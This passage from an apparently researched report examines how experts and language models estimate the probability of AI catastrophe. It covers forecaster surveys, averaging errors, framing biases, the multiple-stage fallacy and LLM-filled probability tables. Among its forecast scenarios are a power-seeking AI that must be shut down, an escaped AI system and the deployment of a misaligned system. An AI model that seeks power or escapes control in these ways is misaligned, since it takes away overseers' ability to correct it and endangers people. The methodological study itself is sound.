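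From these three numbers, the researchers calculated each event's value of information, the share of a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction that learning whether the event happens would remove on average. The factor in the table is the probability of extinction if the event happens, divided by the overall probability of extinction. Superforecasters put that overall probability at 0.25% on average, and experts at 16.8%.

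| Event | Superforecasters: chance, factor, value | Experts: chance, factor, value |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems shut many people out of money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs, by 2030 | 16%, 13.4, 3.55% | 37%, 1.9, 1.26% |
| Developers shut down a costly AI that seeks power, by 2050 | 38%, 2.4, 1.59% | 54%, 1.4, 3.00% |
| AI kills over a million people unintentionally and the world responds poorly, by 2050 | 6%, 23.2, 6.34% | not asked |
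| No aligned AGI exists by 2070 | 34%, 0.8, 0.37% | 46%, 1.5, 14.71% |

The questions that resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative to superforecasters as popular AI questions on forecasting websites (p = 0.025). With so few forecasters, one person could decide a ranking. The superforecasters' top question for 2030 ranked first because one of them gave the event a 0.5% chance but said it would raise their probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. Most of the experts were already worried about AI, and McCaslin and colleagues do not present them as typical.

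The forecasters may well have intended the monotonicity violation in the last row of the table. The lack of an aligned AGI lowered their probability of extinction, although it sounds like a danger. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took it as a sign that no AGI of any kind would exist. The events in the first two rows could also have changed the probability in the opposite direction. When the Forecasting Research Institute summarised the study online, a reader asked why a warning would raise the risk, since it might also push governments and companies to act. In another of the institute's studies, a group that included many of the same experts thought that warnings in which AI killed large numbers of people would lower the risk.

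### What the survey could and couldn't catch

The survey software checked whether a forecaster's answers made extinction together with the event more likely than extinction overall. For example, someone who gives 17% for extinction, 50% for the event and 40% for extinction if the event happens fails the check, because 50% × 40% = 20%, which is more than 17%. The software then asked the forecaster to revise, once per question, and the researchers followed up on any answers that were still incoherent at the end. McCaslin and colleagues say that forecasters often failed this check at first. In the earlier interviews, one person gave incoherent probabilities for three events, and the researchers left those probabilities out of their averages.

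An answer can pass the test and still be far from what the forecaster believes. With 17% for extinction, 37% for the event and 45% for extinction if the event happens, the probability of both is 16.65%, just under the 17% limit. But these answers imply only a 0.6% probability of extinction if the event doesn't happen. The survey did not ask for that figure, so a forecaster who would have said 10% had no chance to notice the conflict.

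Coherent answers can also be unstable. The superforecasters gave quick answers two months before the longer survey, and for the 2030 events, the values of information from the two rounds had a correlation of only 0.03. The person behind the top 2030 question had given it about a fourteenth as much value in the first round.

### Coherent forecasters with incoherent averages

The report's diagram of the experts' views shows the probability of extinction with and without each of three events. The same numbers appear in the thesis chapter *Context and Theoretical Foundations*. For each event, the average of the two probabilities, weighted by the chances that the event does and doesn't happen, should equal the same overall probability of extinction. For the first event, the average is 0.37 × 31.6% + 0.63 × 14.3% = 20.7%.

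| Event | Chance | Extinction if it happens | Extinction if not | Implied overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI shuts many people out, by 2030 | 37% | 31.6% | 14.3% | 20.7% |
| Power-seeking AI shut down, by 2050 | 54% | 23.4% | 10.5% | 17.5% |
| No aligned AGI, by 2070 | 46% | 25.0% | 13.7% | 18.9% |

The diagram gives 17% as the overall figure. The gap arises because McCaslin and colleagues averaged the chance of the event and the factors separately, then multiplied the average factors by 17%. It is not evidence that any expert was incoherent. The survey did not ask for the probability of extinction without the event, so the researchers derived it from each expert's other answers, which means each expert's probabilities fit together exactly.

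Two invented experts show how this happens. The first is based on a real expert in the survey, who gave the 2030 event a 5% chance but said it would triple the risk.

| | Event | Extinction if it happens | Extinction if not | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 5% | 51% | 15.2% | 17% |
| Second expert | 69% | 20.4% | 9.4% | 17% |
| Average of each column | 37% | 35.7% | 12.3% | 17% |
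| Overall probability implied by the averages | | | | 21.0% |

Both experts are coherent and say 17%, but the averaged table implies 21%. The first expert would be alarmed by the event because they don't expect it, while the averaged table combines that alarm with a 37% chance of the event.

Averaging the probabilities of complete outcomes avoids the error. The chance that the event and extinction both happen is 2.55% for the first expert and 14.1% for the second, or 8.3% on average. Dividing by 37% gives a probability of extinction of 22.5% if the event happens, and the same method gives 13.8% if it doesn't. These do average to 17%, and the event now looks much less alarming than the 35.7% suggested. (Other ways to pool experts raise separate questions.)

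The superforecasters' averages break the rule that the software enforced for each person. They gave the 2030 event an average chance of 16% and an average update factor of 13.4. The product is 2.1, so extinction together with the event would be about twice as likely as extinction overall. One person's hundredfold update causes this. The other seven gave the event an average chance of 18% and an average factor of about 1.

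Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, considers whether to repair two influenza experts' incoherent probabilities before or after averaging them. For an event and its opposite, the order doesn't matter with least-squares repair and plain averaging. With conditional probabilities, the average can still need repair even if each expert's probabilities were made coherent first.

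McCaslin and colleagues also had seven superforecasters complete what amounts to a full conditional probability table. For each of the 16 combinations of four events, the forecasters estimated the probability of that combination and the probability of extinction given that combination. The form required the probabilities of the combinations to add up to 100% and displayed the overall probability of extinction that the answers implied. One forecaster's overall probability rose from 0.1% in the main survey to 0.4% in this one, and another's rose from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues say that recent events or the exercise itself may explain the changes. If the exercise was the cause, these two forecasters' original estimates were about a quarter of what their beliefs about the ways extinction could happen implied.

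The group's probability rose from 0.25% to 0.94%. The eight original answers add up to about 2%, and the two revisions add 3.5 percentage points, so seven people can average at most about 0.8%. The rest of the rise, from 0.8% to 0.94%, probably comes from averaging the chances of the combinations separately from the chances of extinction.

Medians can mislead in the same way. In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith reports superforecasters' May 2023 answers about his six premises. Their medians were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%, which multiply to about 0.2%, but the median direct estimate for all six premises together was 1%. This fivefold gap is possible even if every superforecaster was coherent. Suppose three people give two premises 90% and 10%, 10% and 90%, and 10% and 10%. Their products are 9%, 9% and 1%, with a median of 9%, but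 the median for each premise is 10%, and those medians multiply to 1%. Only the superforecasters' individual answers could show whether they were coherent, and each person was also asked whether their product differed from their direct estimate.

Two other medians from the same project appear to contradict each other. The superforecasters gave an 80% chance that it will be possible and affordable to build the systems in Carlsmith's first premise by 2070, but only a 40% chance of AGI by then. Carlsmith points out that the two thresholds are defined differently, so both numbers can be right, though he leaves open whether the definitions differ enough to justify such a large gap. Calculation can't settle that unless the forecasters answer both questions using the same definition.

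## How the structure offered shapes the answers

An expert's estimates can be consistent with the laws of probability and still depend on how the modeller drew the diagram, because the expert sees the modeller's list of causes, states and steps before giving a number. Naming more routes to a catastrophe tends to raise its estimated probability, while naming more steps that must all happen tends to lower it.

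### Missing branches

In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published the best-known experiments, which used a fault tree, a diagram of the ways something can go wrong, for a car that won't start. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the main figures. College students estimated how many of every 100 failures to start came from each category on the tree. One group saw six named categories and two other groups saw only three of those six, with "all other problems" included on every tree. The instructions warned everyone that the named categories probably did not cover every possibility.

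| Category | Full tree (93 students) | Starting, ignition and mischief removed (29) | Battery, fuel and engine removed (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | – |
| Starting system | 19.5% | – | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | – | 34.3% |
| Other engine problems | 7.6% | 11.6% | – |
| Mischief | 5.1% | – | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
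| "All other problems", if it had absorbed the removed branches | – | 46.8% | 61.1% |

The students moved only 16% of the missing branches' share into "all other problems" in one group and 28% in the other, and spread the rest over the branches they could see. If they had noticed the gaps, they would have moved the whole share into "all other problems".

Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience did only slightly better. Those who saw a shortened tree assigned 21.5% to "all other problems", but the answers of mechanics who saw the full tree implied that it should get 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students, although the mechanics moved about 40% of those branches' share into "all other problems". The two groups of mechanics had only 16 and 13 people.

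The "right" figures in these comparisons come from people who saw the full tree, not from repair records. The experiment therefore shows that the diagram changes people's answers, but not which diagram gives the most accurate ones.

In a follow-up study, people who saw a shortened tree also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start overall. This matters more for a catastrophe model, where the total is the main result. If a modeller leaves out half the routes, both the leak and the direct estimate of the total may be too low.

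The original paper, *Fault trees*, also reports that a branch seemed more important when it was presented as two branches. Adding detail to the whole tree had only small effects, so uneven detail seems riskier than extra detail throughout. If a specialist in biological weapons draws a diagram with three branches for pathogens and one for escaped AI systems, the answers are likely to lean towards pathogens.

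### Unpacking a description

Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler offered a general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). In their theory, people judge descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some support, meaning the strength of the evidence a person finds for it. The judged probability of A rather than B is:

P(A rather than B) = support for A / (support for A + support for B)

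Unpacking a description, which means listing the possibilities inside it, usually increases its support. Suppose "an AI catastrophe" has a support of 1 and "no AI catastrophe" a support of 9 (the numbers are invented), so the judged probability of catastrophe is 10%. If the question instead asks about "a catastrophe from an escaped system, an engineered pathogen, an automated war or anything else involving AI", the support might rise to 1.6 and the probability to 15%. The modeller could just as easily unpack "no AI catastrophe" into "AI progress stalls, developers make their systems safe, governments step in, or things go well for some other reason". If only that side were unpacked and its support rose from 9 to 15, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 10% to 6%.

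Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) tested the theory in *Probability Judgment in Medicine* by describing a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 junior doctors at Stanford. Half the doctors assigned probabilities to two diagnoses and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50% on average. The other half had three more diagnoses on their list, and gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%. Doctors gave gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, 31% on the short list and 16% on the long one.

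In another test, 52 physicians in Tel Aviv read about a man with a heart attack. Each physician judged only one of four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

All four estimates were higher than the published frequencies, so here the detailed questions made the answers less accurate. The physicians knew that colleagues were judging the other outcomes, so the wording wasn't simply a hint that the outcome they were asked about was likely.

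Half of a group of medical students estimated the chance that a patient would survive his hospital stay, and the other half estimated the chance that the same patient would die. The averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. The theory predicts this for two outcomes, since each is the other's only alternative. Asking for both "yes" and "no" on a yes/no child will therefore not reveal the influence of the wording. That influence shows up when a child has several levels of harm and the interviewer asks about each separately.

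Wording can also affect decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues gave another group of students a description of a woman with fever and a headache. When the description named five possible diagnoses, 32% of the students recommended a brain scan, compared with 20% when it named only sinusitis.

### The pull towards equal shares

People also tend to spread probability too evenly across the categories they are shown. Fox and Clemen found this bias in five studies in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005). They suggest that people start by dividing the probability equally and then adjust too little for what they know. The bias was weaker in people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis showed it too.

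*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* describes such answers as a mixture of the person's real belief and an equal share. With n categories and a weight w on the equal share, a simple version is:

answer = w × (1/n) + (1 − w) × belief

Suppose an expert believes the probability of catastrophe is 2%, and w, the weight their answer gives to an even split across the options, is 10%. Their answer to a yes/no question would be 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 2% = 6.8%. With four levels of harm, the highest being "catastrophic", they would give that level 4.3%, and with ten levels they would give it 2.8%.

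The pull distorts small probabilities most. In the three-node example, the same weight would change the four rows from 20%, 3%, 1% and 0.25% to 23%, 7.7%, 5.9% and 5.2%. The riskiest row would rise by about a seventh, but the safest would become about 21 times as high. The network's total would rise from 2% to 6.8%, with much of the increase coming from the safest row.

The 10% weight is only an illustration, and some people resist the pull. Someone who answers 0.25% to a yes/no question, as the superforecasters did on average for extinction by 2100, can't have a weight above 0.5%. But knowledge of the subject probably helps less with AI catastrophe than it did in these studies, because nobody has seen one.

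The grammar of a question can change how many categories people think of. People asked whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week may think of two outcomes, while people asked whether the hottest day will be Sunday may think of seven. Fox and Rottenstreich reported this effect in 2003. Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated the work in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* and called the replication mostly successful, with weaker effects. FORRT's online list of replications records the result as mixed in its entry *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*.

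### Long chains and many routes

Small biases in individual answers grow when the model combines them. The table shows the combined probability when experts give each necessary step 60%, or each independent route 5%, regardless of how many steps or routes the modeller lists.

| Number listed | All must happen, 60% each | Any one is enough, 5% each |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 14.3% |
| 6 | 4.7% | 26.5% |
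| 10 | 0.6% | 40.1% |
| 20 | 0.004% | 64.2% |

Splitting six steps into ten makes the catastrophe look almost eight times less likely if the expert's average answer stays the same. To keep the total at 4.7%, the expert would have to raise that average to 74% just because the modeller used a finer division. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* describes the opposite problem with lists of alternative routes to an event. If people are unwilling to give any route less than a few per cent, a long enough list makes almost any event look likely.

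Many tables contain a chain of necessary steps without looking like one. Every structural zero marks a necessary condition, so Pilditch's catastrophe table, with 30 zeros in 32 rows, works much like a list of steps. A noisy-OR table instead lists alternative routes to the outcome. The two structures can push the overall probability in opposite directions, even if the same experts fill them in.

A chain can also give the wrong total because experts fail to learn from the earlier steps. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI alignment is very hard, in which case each of six steps towards catastrophe has a probability of 90%. If alignment is easier, each has a probability of 40%. The first step then has a probability of 50%. But every step that occurs is evidence that alignment is hard, so the later steps become more likely:

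| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, given all the earlier steps | 50% | 58% | 68% | 77% | 83% | 87% |

The product of the six conditional probabilities is 11%. An expert who answers 50% every time gets 1.6%, which is too low by a factor of seven. To avoid the error, the expert has to imagine five unwelcome surprises in a row and work out what they would then believe about alignment.

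Direct estimates go wrong too, but in the opposite direction. According to a 1974 passage attributed to Kahneman and reprinted on the website Farnam Street, people overestimate events that need several things to happen and underestimate events that can happen in several ways, because they start from the probability of a single step or route and don't move far enough from it. Ten steps at 90% each give 35%, and ten routes at 10% each give 65%, but most people would expect figures closer to 90% and 10%. For a long chain, a direct estimate may therefore be too high and a product too low, with the right answer somewhere in between.

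### The dispute over the multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, objected in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* to the practice of reaching a small probability by multiplying the probabilities of a list of stages. His main example was an August 2015 forecast in which Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and arrived at about 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave 74%.

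Yudkowsky names three errors. People don't condition each stage on all the earlier ones, or don't update far enough when they try. They overlook other ways of reaching the outcome. They also prefer moderate probabilities, so anyone who wants an event to look unlikely can list more stages. He adds that people who have read about overconfidence are especially prone to this preference. The market's 74% required about 90% for one stage and 80% for the other, estimates that would have sounded reckless without a market to support them.

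One surprising nomination is weak evidence that 2% was a bad forecast, and Yudkowsky allows that a low estimate might not have been crazy. The 25% gives better grounds for criticism, because it shows that Silver did not account for what the earlier stages would reveal when he estimated the later ones.

Several readers rejected the word "fallacy". One said it blurs the difference between dividing an event into stages and making the three errors while doing so. Another, who had taken part in a large forecasting tournament called the Good Judgment Project, recalled that the top forecasters used the method all the time. Readers also defended the writer Jeff Kaufman, whom Yudkowsky had accused of the errors for estimating the chance of reviving a frozen body from about 30 stages. Kaufman had conditioned each stage on the earlier ones, though one defender of the criticism doubted that anybody could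 do this properly for 30 events. Kaufman later removed the stages he thought very likely to succeed, which is sensible because ten steps at 95% each lower the final probability by 40%.

Carlsmith's six premises are an obvious target for this criticism, and he discusses the risk himself. The shorter argument in his appendix is a partial check. Combining the premise about incentives with the next one raises his total from 5.1% to 5.6% if the other premises keep their figures, so at least that split made little difference to his own answers. The fivefold gap between the superforecasters' multiplied medians and their direct estimate fits the criticism better, though multiplying medians could explain the gap by itself.

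*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, from the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, puts Carlsmith's premises into an interactive model. It also includes estimates by AI safety researchers who reviewed his report for the funder Open Philanthropy. The median of the totals implied by the reviewers' answers is 9.15%. The model shows no total for a few reviewers who were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's way of dividing the problem, so the median covers only those who accepted it. The median is too low if the others were reluctant because they thought a chain of premises makes the risk look too small, and it may be too high if they thought the argument was confused from the start.

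The project's members defend explicit models because such models show people where they disagree. They cite a dispute over old oil platforms off Santa Barbara, where a shared model helped 20 of 22 organisations agree on a plan after decades of deadlock. But people know far more about oil platforms than about future AI systems. The members also cite a study in which superforecasters and AI safety experts agreed on many predictions about AI but still disagreed about the risk. They suspect that the superforecasters generally distrusted abstract arguments, which no single premise would reveal.

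The same problem affects quantified safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. Murray and colleagues note that high confidence in the main claim requires extremely high confidence in every supporting claim, and accept that this partly applies to their own method. Twenty claims at 99% each give only 82% when multiplied together, and a total of 99% requires 99.95% for each. A reluctance to give extreme probabilities therefore makes the outcome at the end of the chain look unlikely, whether that outcome is catastrophe or safety.

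### Decomposed against direct estimates

If both methods have biases, the practical question is which one comes closer to the truth. In 2026 a critic of SaferAI's cyberattack models argued in an online exchange that experts would do better if the modeller simply described an AI model and asked for the expected yearly damage. In the critic's view, the models' simple multiplication omits effects that could each change the answer a lot:

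- Attackers try harder when attacks become profitable.
- Defenders spend more as their losses grow.
- Attackers hit the easiest targets first, so later attacks bring in less.
- Companies or governments might step in drastically if damage became very high.
- Defenders can use the same AI models to find their own weaknesses.

An expert who estimates the total can allow for all of these, at least roughly.

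Jakub Kryś replied for the modellers that experts in their workshops found narrow questions easier to reason about, and that groups agreed on them more readily. He also cited a standard textbook on elicitation, *Uncertain Judgments*, which refers to studies from 1988, 1994 and 1996 as evidence that finer questions give better answers. He conceded that these studies are old and may not apply to this kind of model. He was also unsure whether combining the answers cancels the benefit of asking finer questions.

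His other argument, which does not depend on accuracy, is that a total alone can't show where the risk comes from. The modellers want to know which safeguards and tests matter most, so they use Shapley values, which divide the total among the factors by averaging how much each one adds over every possible order of introducing them. Kryś thinks an explicit network makes experts' disagreements clearer than simply asking them to name the main factors would.

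The critic objected that the easier agreement can mislead, because experts who agree on every part but not on the total must disagree about the model, and reporting only the parts hides this. Suppose two experts both give a 50% chance that a system escapes and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it does, but one puts the total chance of catastrophe at 5% and the other at 30%. The second expert must have in mind routes to catastrophe that the diagram leaves out. A modeller who collects only the two parts would report 5% and no disagreement.

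The modellers answered that experts who estimate a total directly may be imagining quite different scenarios, so their disagreement is hard to interpret. They had not tested this. They would like to collect both kinds of estimate and check the detailed ones against the direct ones, but lacked the time and the money to pay the experts.

The older studies favour decomposition, but neither side had compared the methods on AI risks, and there are no catastrophe outcomes to score such a comparison against. The case for the detailed model seems strongest when the modeller wants to compare safeguards. It would be unwise to rely on either method alone to estimate the total risk.

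### Remedies

The easiest remedy is to ask for the total probability before showing the diagram, so that the modeller has one number the diagram cannot have influenced. A large gap between this number and the calculated total is a reason to discuss missing routes or doubts counted more than once. But the direct number can influence later answers. *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* (Prava, Clemen and colleagues, 2016) models an answer given online or in a workbook as a mixture of the expert's belief, a pull towards equal shares, and the expert's replies to earlier questions. If an earlier answer of 5% has a weight of 20% and the expert's belief has the rest, an expert who believes 20% for the next row will write 17%. Leaving a day or more between the two tasks might help.

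Using two structures that divide the problem differently makes the bias easier to see. One could list what must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, and the other what must go right to prevent it. If moderate answers are distorting the results, the first will give too low a probability of catastrophe and the second too high a one.

An analyst can measure the pull towards equal shares by asking the same question in two versions. In the example above, the expert gave 6.8% with two categories and 4.3% with four. The answer fell by 2.5 points while the equal share fell by 25, from 50% to 25%, so the weight on the equal share is 2.5/25, or 10%. Removing the equal share's contribution gives (6.8% − 5%) / 0.9 = 2%, the expert's real belief. However, the expert may remember the first answer when giving the second. Giving the versions to separate groups avoids this but needs many people, because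 AI experts' answers to the same question can be as far apart as 15% and 80%.

Another approach is to ask only questions with the same number of categories and then subtract one answer from another. Suppose an expert believes there is a 5% chance of an AI disaster with more than a million deaths and a 2% chance of one with more than ten million. With the same 10% weight, the expert would answer 9.5% and 6.8% to two yes/no questions. The difference is 2.7%, close to the expert's real 3% for a disaster between the two sizes, whereas asking about that range directly would give 7.7%. Subtraction can't correct the most extreme category, because there is nothing beyond it to subtract, and that category is usually the one that matters in a catastrophe model.

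An explicit entry for other routes is necessary but not enough. Every tree in the car experiment had one, and people still put too little probability in it. Redelmeier and colleagues advise unpacking broad categories and comparing possibilities at a similar level of detail. For a catastrophe model, the expert could list several routes missing from the diagram before estimating the leak. But long lists inflate estimates, and no experiment described here shows how much detail gives the most accurate answer. A modeller could track how the leak changes as the list grows and report the range. Asking for frequencies instead of probabilities may also help, because *Support Theory* reports less inflation with frequencies.

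The interactive version of Carlsmith's model lets users weight his chain against other kinds of argument, such as the comparison with species that lost out to a more capable one. This limits the chain's influence, but the weights are themselves guesses.

Letting experts draw the graph removes the most obvious source of influence and might have kept Carlsmith's reluctant reviewers in the exercise. It would also address a complaint from some of SaferAI's experts, who felt that the AI test in a question had little to do with the attack step they had to judge. But people can overlook things in their own diagrams too. Slovic and colleagues give the example of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, whose designers had treated five emergency cooling systems as independent. Because the systems' cables ran close together, one fire damaged all five.

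Separate graphs also take more time, and the modeller can't average their tables row by row because the rows describe different situations. The modeller can still compare the totals and ask each expert to look for causes missing from the others' graphs before anyone gives a number.

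## Having language models fill the tables

A language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, can answer in minutes a set of questions that would take experts weeks. Getting five answers for each of the 256 rows in an eight-parent table takes only 1,280 queries. Some modellers ask the model for its own probabilities. Others give it a text, such as Carlsmith's report, and have it extract the author's probabilities. Either way, the modeller gets a complete table of plausible numbers but can't tell from the numbers alone how good they are.

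### A test on 80 published networks

*Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (Nafar, Venable and colleagues, 2025) compares language models' probabilities with published tables. The study used 80 networks on subjects from medicine to finance, none with more than 50 nodes. The models received a description of each node and had to supply every row of its table. The eight models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and three "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Much stronger models have since replaced all eight.

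The researchers used one prompt to request a whole row at once and another to request the probability of each state of the child separately, for example how likely lung cancer is in a smoker, and then how likely its absence is. The separate answers may not add up to 100%, so the researchers divided each by their sum. If a model gives four levels of harm 95%, 10%, 5% and 3%, the total is 113%, and the 3% for the worst level becomes 2.7%. This makes the row valid but hides the contradiction, so a modeller should keep the original answers.

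Nafar and colleagues measured error with the KL divergence, weighting each row by how often its combination of parent states occurs. The best of their simple baselines was a uniform guess, which gives every state the same probability. Seven of the eight models did better when asked about each state separately than when asked for the whole row. The five models without extended reasoning beat the uniform guess with both prompts. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did worse than their non-reasoning counterparts.

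The researchers tested two other baselines. In the first, they swapped the names of the variables, so that a question might ask about construction time given lung cancer. The models then did little better than random numbers, so their answers depended on what the variables meant. The second baseline used the probability that a model would produce the word "true" next, instead of asking for a number, and did worse than random numbers.

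A uniform guess is easy to beat when the event is rare. In the three-node example, the probability of catastrophe is 0.25% when there is no misaligned system and monitoring works. The KL divergence from that row is 0.97 bits for a uniform guess of 50% and 0.06 bits for a model's answer of 5%. But 5% is still 20 times the correct value, and using it would raise the network's total probability of catastrophe from 2% to 4.7%.

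The published tables are also an imperfect standard. Some of the networks in the collection use numbers that experts supplied or researchers invented for demonstration, so matching them doesn't always make an estimate right. Because the networks are public, Nafar and colleagues also can't rule out that the language models had seen some of them in training.

GPT-4o did best on medical networks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet on engineering and Gemini 1.5 Pro on business. Claude did best of all where the published probabilities were close to 0% or 100% and worst where they were more even, which suggests overconfidence. The models also did poorly on a network that predicts industrial dust explosions, which is probably the closest of the networks discussed to a catastrophe model. Nafar and colleagues warn that beating a uniform guess does not make a model fit for safety-critical work, where they would treat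 its numbers only as initial estimates.

### Combining a model's answers with data

Nafar and colleagues also tested the models' answers as a starting point that data could correct. For each state of the child, their formula is:

probability = (α × model's probability + matching cases with that state) / (α + all matching cases)

A matching case is a recorded case with the row's combination of parent states, and α is the number of cases the model's answer counts as. In the main test, α was one divided by the total number of cases, so with ten cases the model's answer counts as a tenth of a case. Suppose the model gives 20% for a row. If the row has one matching case, in which the event did not happen, the result is (0.1 × 0.2 + 0) / (0.1 + 1) = 1.8%. If the row has no matching cases, the result stays at 20%.

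At every sample size, this combination beat a uniform guess corrected with the same data. With three cases, it beat both the model alone and 30 cases without the model. With 10,000 cases, the data alone did best.

The researchers then used networks to classify cases in nine real datasets, for example to predict heart disease. The table gives the average F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. Random guessing scored 0.50.

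| Cases used to fill the tables | Learned diagram: data alone | Learned diagram: data and GPT-4o | Simple diagram: data alone | Simple diagram: data and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| All | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

The tables GPT-4o filled in without any data scored 0.57 and 0.61 on the two kinds of diagram. The gains from adding the model were statistically significant with 10 or 20 cases but not with the full set of cases.

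These results offer little support for using a language model to fill a catastrophe table. Nafar and colleagues explain that the model still helped with large samples because some combinations of parent states seldom appear in the data. Nearly every row of a catastrophe table describes such a combination. When a row has no matching cases, the formula returns the model's answer unchanged, so the relevant result is the one for the model alone.

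### Simulated cybersecurity experts

Murray and colleagues needed thousands of estimates for their nine models of cyberattacks, but their nine specialists had covered only the ransomware model, so the team tried Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a substitute. They described five imaginary cybersecurity experts with different skills and gave each description to a separate copy of Claude. In the prompt, they supplied the value of each quantity without AI and told Claude to break a test task into steps, judge their difficulty, and give a first estimate, a range and a final answer. They used a single round because a second did not noticeably improve the estimates.

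They compared the results on the ransomware model with those of the nine specialists.

| | Nine specialists, two rounds | Five simulated experts, one round |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities that attack steps succeed | Used for comparison | Within 6% on average, never more than 15% away |
| Quantities, such as the number of attackers | Used for comparison | Up to 70% lower |
| Spread between experts | Wider | Narrower |
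| Total risk as the AI solves harder tasks | Rises throughout | Sometimes falls |

The simulated experts' lower quantities matter more than their close agreement with the specialists on probabilities, because the model multiplies everything together. Lowering two quantities by 70% each reduces the product by 91%. The specialists' estimates of how much AI increases the total risk were sometimes more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'. Murray and colleagues conclude that the simulated experts may systematically underestimate the risk. Their other eight models rely on simulated experts, although one specialist checked all the values for implausible ones.

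The agreement on probabilities may partly reflect a shared starting point, since the simulated experts and the human specialists both saw the value without AI. A modeller could test this by withholding that value from some experts in each group. Probabilities also can't exceed 100%, which leaves less room for disagreement than with the number of attacks.

The specialists were also an imperfect standard. One gave a figure that was a third of the value without AI, and another gave the same answer for one quantity at all five levels of AI capability. Specialists whose answers were further from the group's average should have given wider ranges, but the correlation between distance and width varied from 0.08 to 0.8.

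The decreases in the last row of the table are surprising because the prompt stated that an AI able to solve a hard task could also solve all the easier ones, and a more capable AI should not help attackers less. Murray and colleagues suggest that the model may have responded to how relevant each task was to the attack step, or that its judgment of difficulty was more accurate than their ranking. The specialists saw all the tasks together, which may have led them to keep their answers in order of task difficulty.

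### Checking coherence and independence

Language models make the coherence checks much easier to run. A human expert remembers earlier answers and can adjust a later one to fit, but a modeller can put each question to a language model in a new conversation, with no record of its other answers. The three-node example would take seven questions, including one for the overall probability of catastrophe. The modeller can repeat the check for every node in the network, with reversed conditions and different wording.

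Five personas are not five independent experts, because the same model produces all their answers. Averaging helps most when people make different mistakes. If the errors of n experts have the same spread and each pair has a correlation of ρ, the average is as good as that of this many independent experts:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If the personas' errors had a correlation of 0.8, five personas would provide about as much information as 1.2 independent experts, and a thousand would provide about as much as 1.25. Nine people whose errors had a correlation of 0.3 would provide about as much as 2.6. These correlations are invented, and Murray and colleagues did not measure the real ones. A high correlation would produce the narrow spread seen among the simulated experts, but the personas could also have genuinely agreed, as the researchers note. A modeller who treated their agreement as certainty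 would report too narrow a range.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly doesn't help much. Nafar and colleagues took up to five answers per question and found no meaningful change in their overall results, probably because they had set the models to vary their answers very little. Using models from different developers seems more promising, since Claude and Gemini had opposite tendencies in the same study. But developers train their models on much of the same text, so the models will share some errors. A modeller could estimate how strongly the errors are correlated by asking questions with known answers, but, as with Cooke's method, no such questions closely resemble those about catastrophe.

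### Extracting the probabilities in a text

When a model extracts an author's probabilities, the author can check the result, because the right answer is what the author believes. *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Bayreuth, presents a system that does this for arguments about AI risk. The system uses GPT-4 and Claude in two stages. In the first, a model reads the text and lists the variables and the arrows between them. The software then writes the questions needed to fill the tables, and a model answers them in the second stage. A person can correct the diagram between the stages.

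The system produced a network of 23 nodes and 29 arrows from Carlsmith's report, with more than 100 questions. The software generates two questions for every table row, one for "yes" and one for "no", and also questions about each node's overall probability. For a textbook example with three nodes, in which rain and a sprinkler make grass wet, it generates 18 questions where seven would be enough.

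Carlsmith's main argument contains six probabilities, so most of the 100 questions have no direct answer in his report. The thesis's main chapter, *AMTAIR*, says the model used Carlsmith's estimates where it could and inferred "reasonable values" elsewhere. But the second-stage prompt printed there tells the model to "estimate" the probabilities and includes only the diagram and the questions, not Carlsmith's text. Many of the numbers in the network named after Carlsmith are therefore probably the model's own.

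The prompt also contains a sample node with an overall probability of 70% and a first row of 90%. The extracted node for whether developers deploy a misaligned system has the same two figures. This may be a coincidence, but sample numbers in a prompt could influence a model's answers, just as seeing a number beforehand can influence a human expert's.

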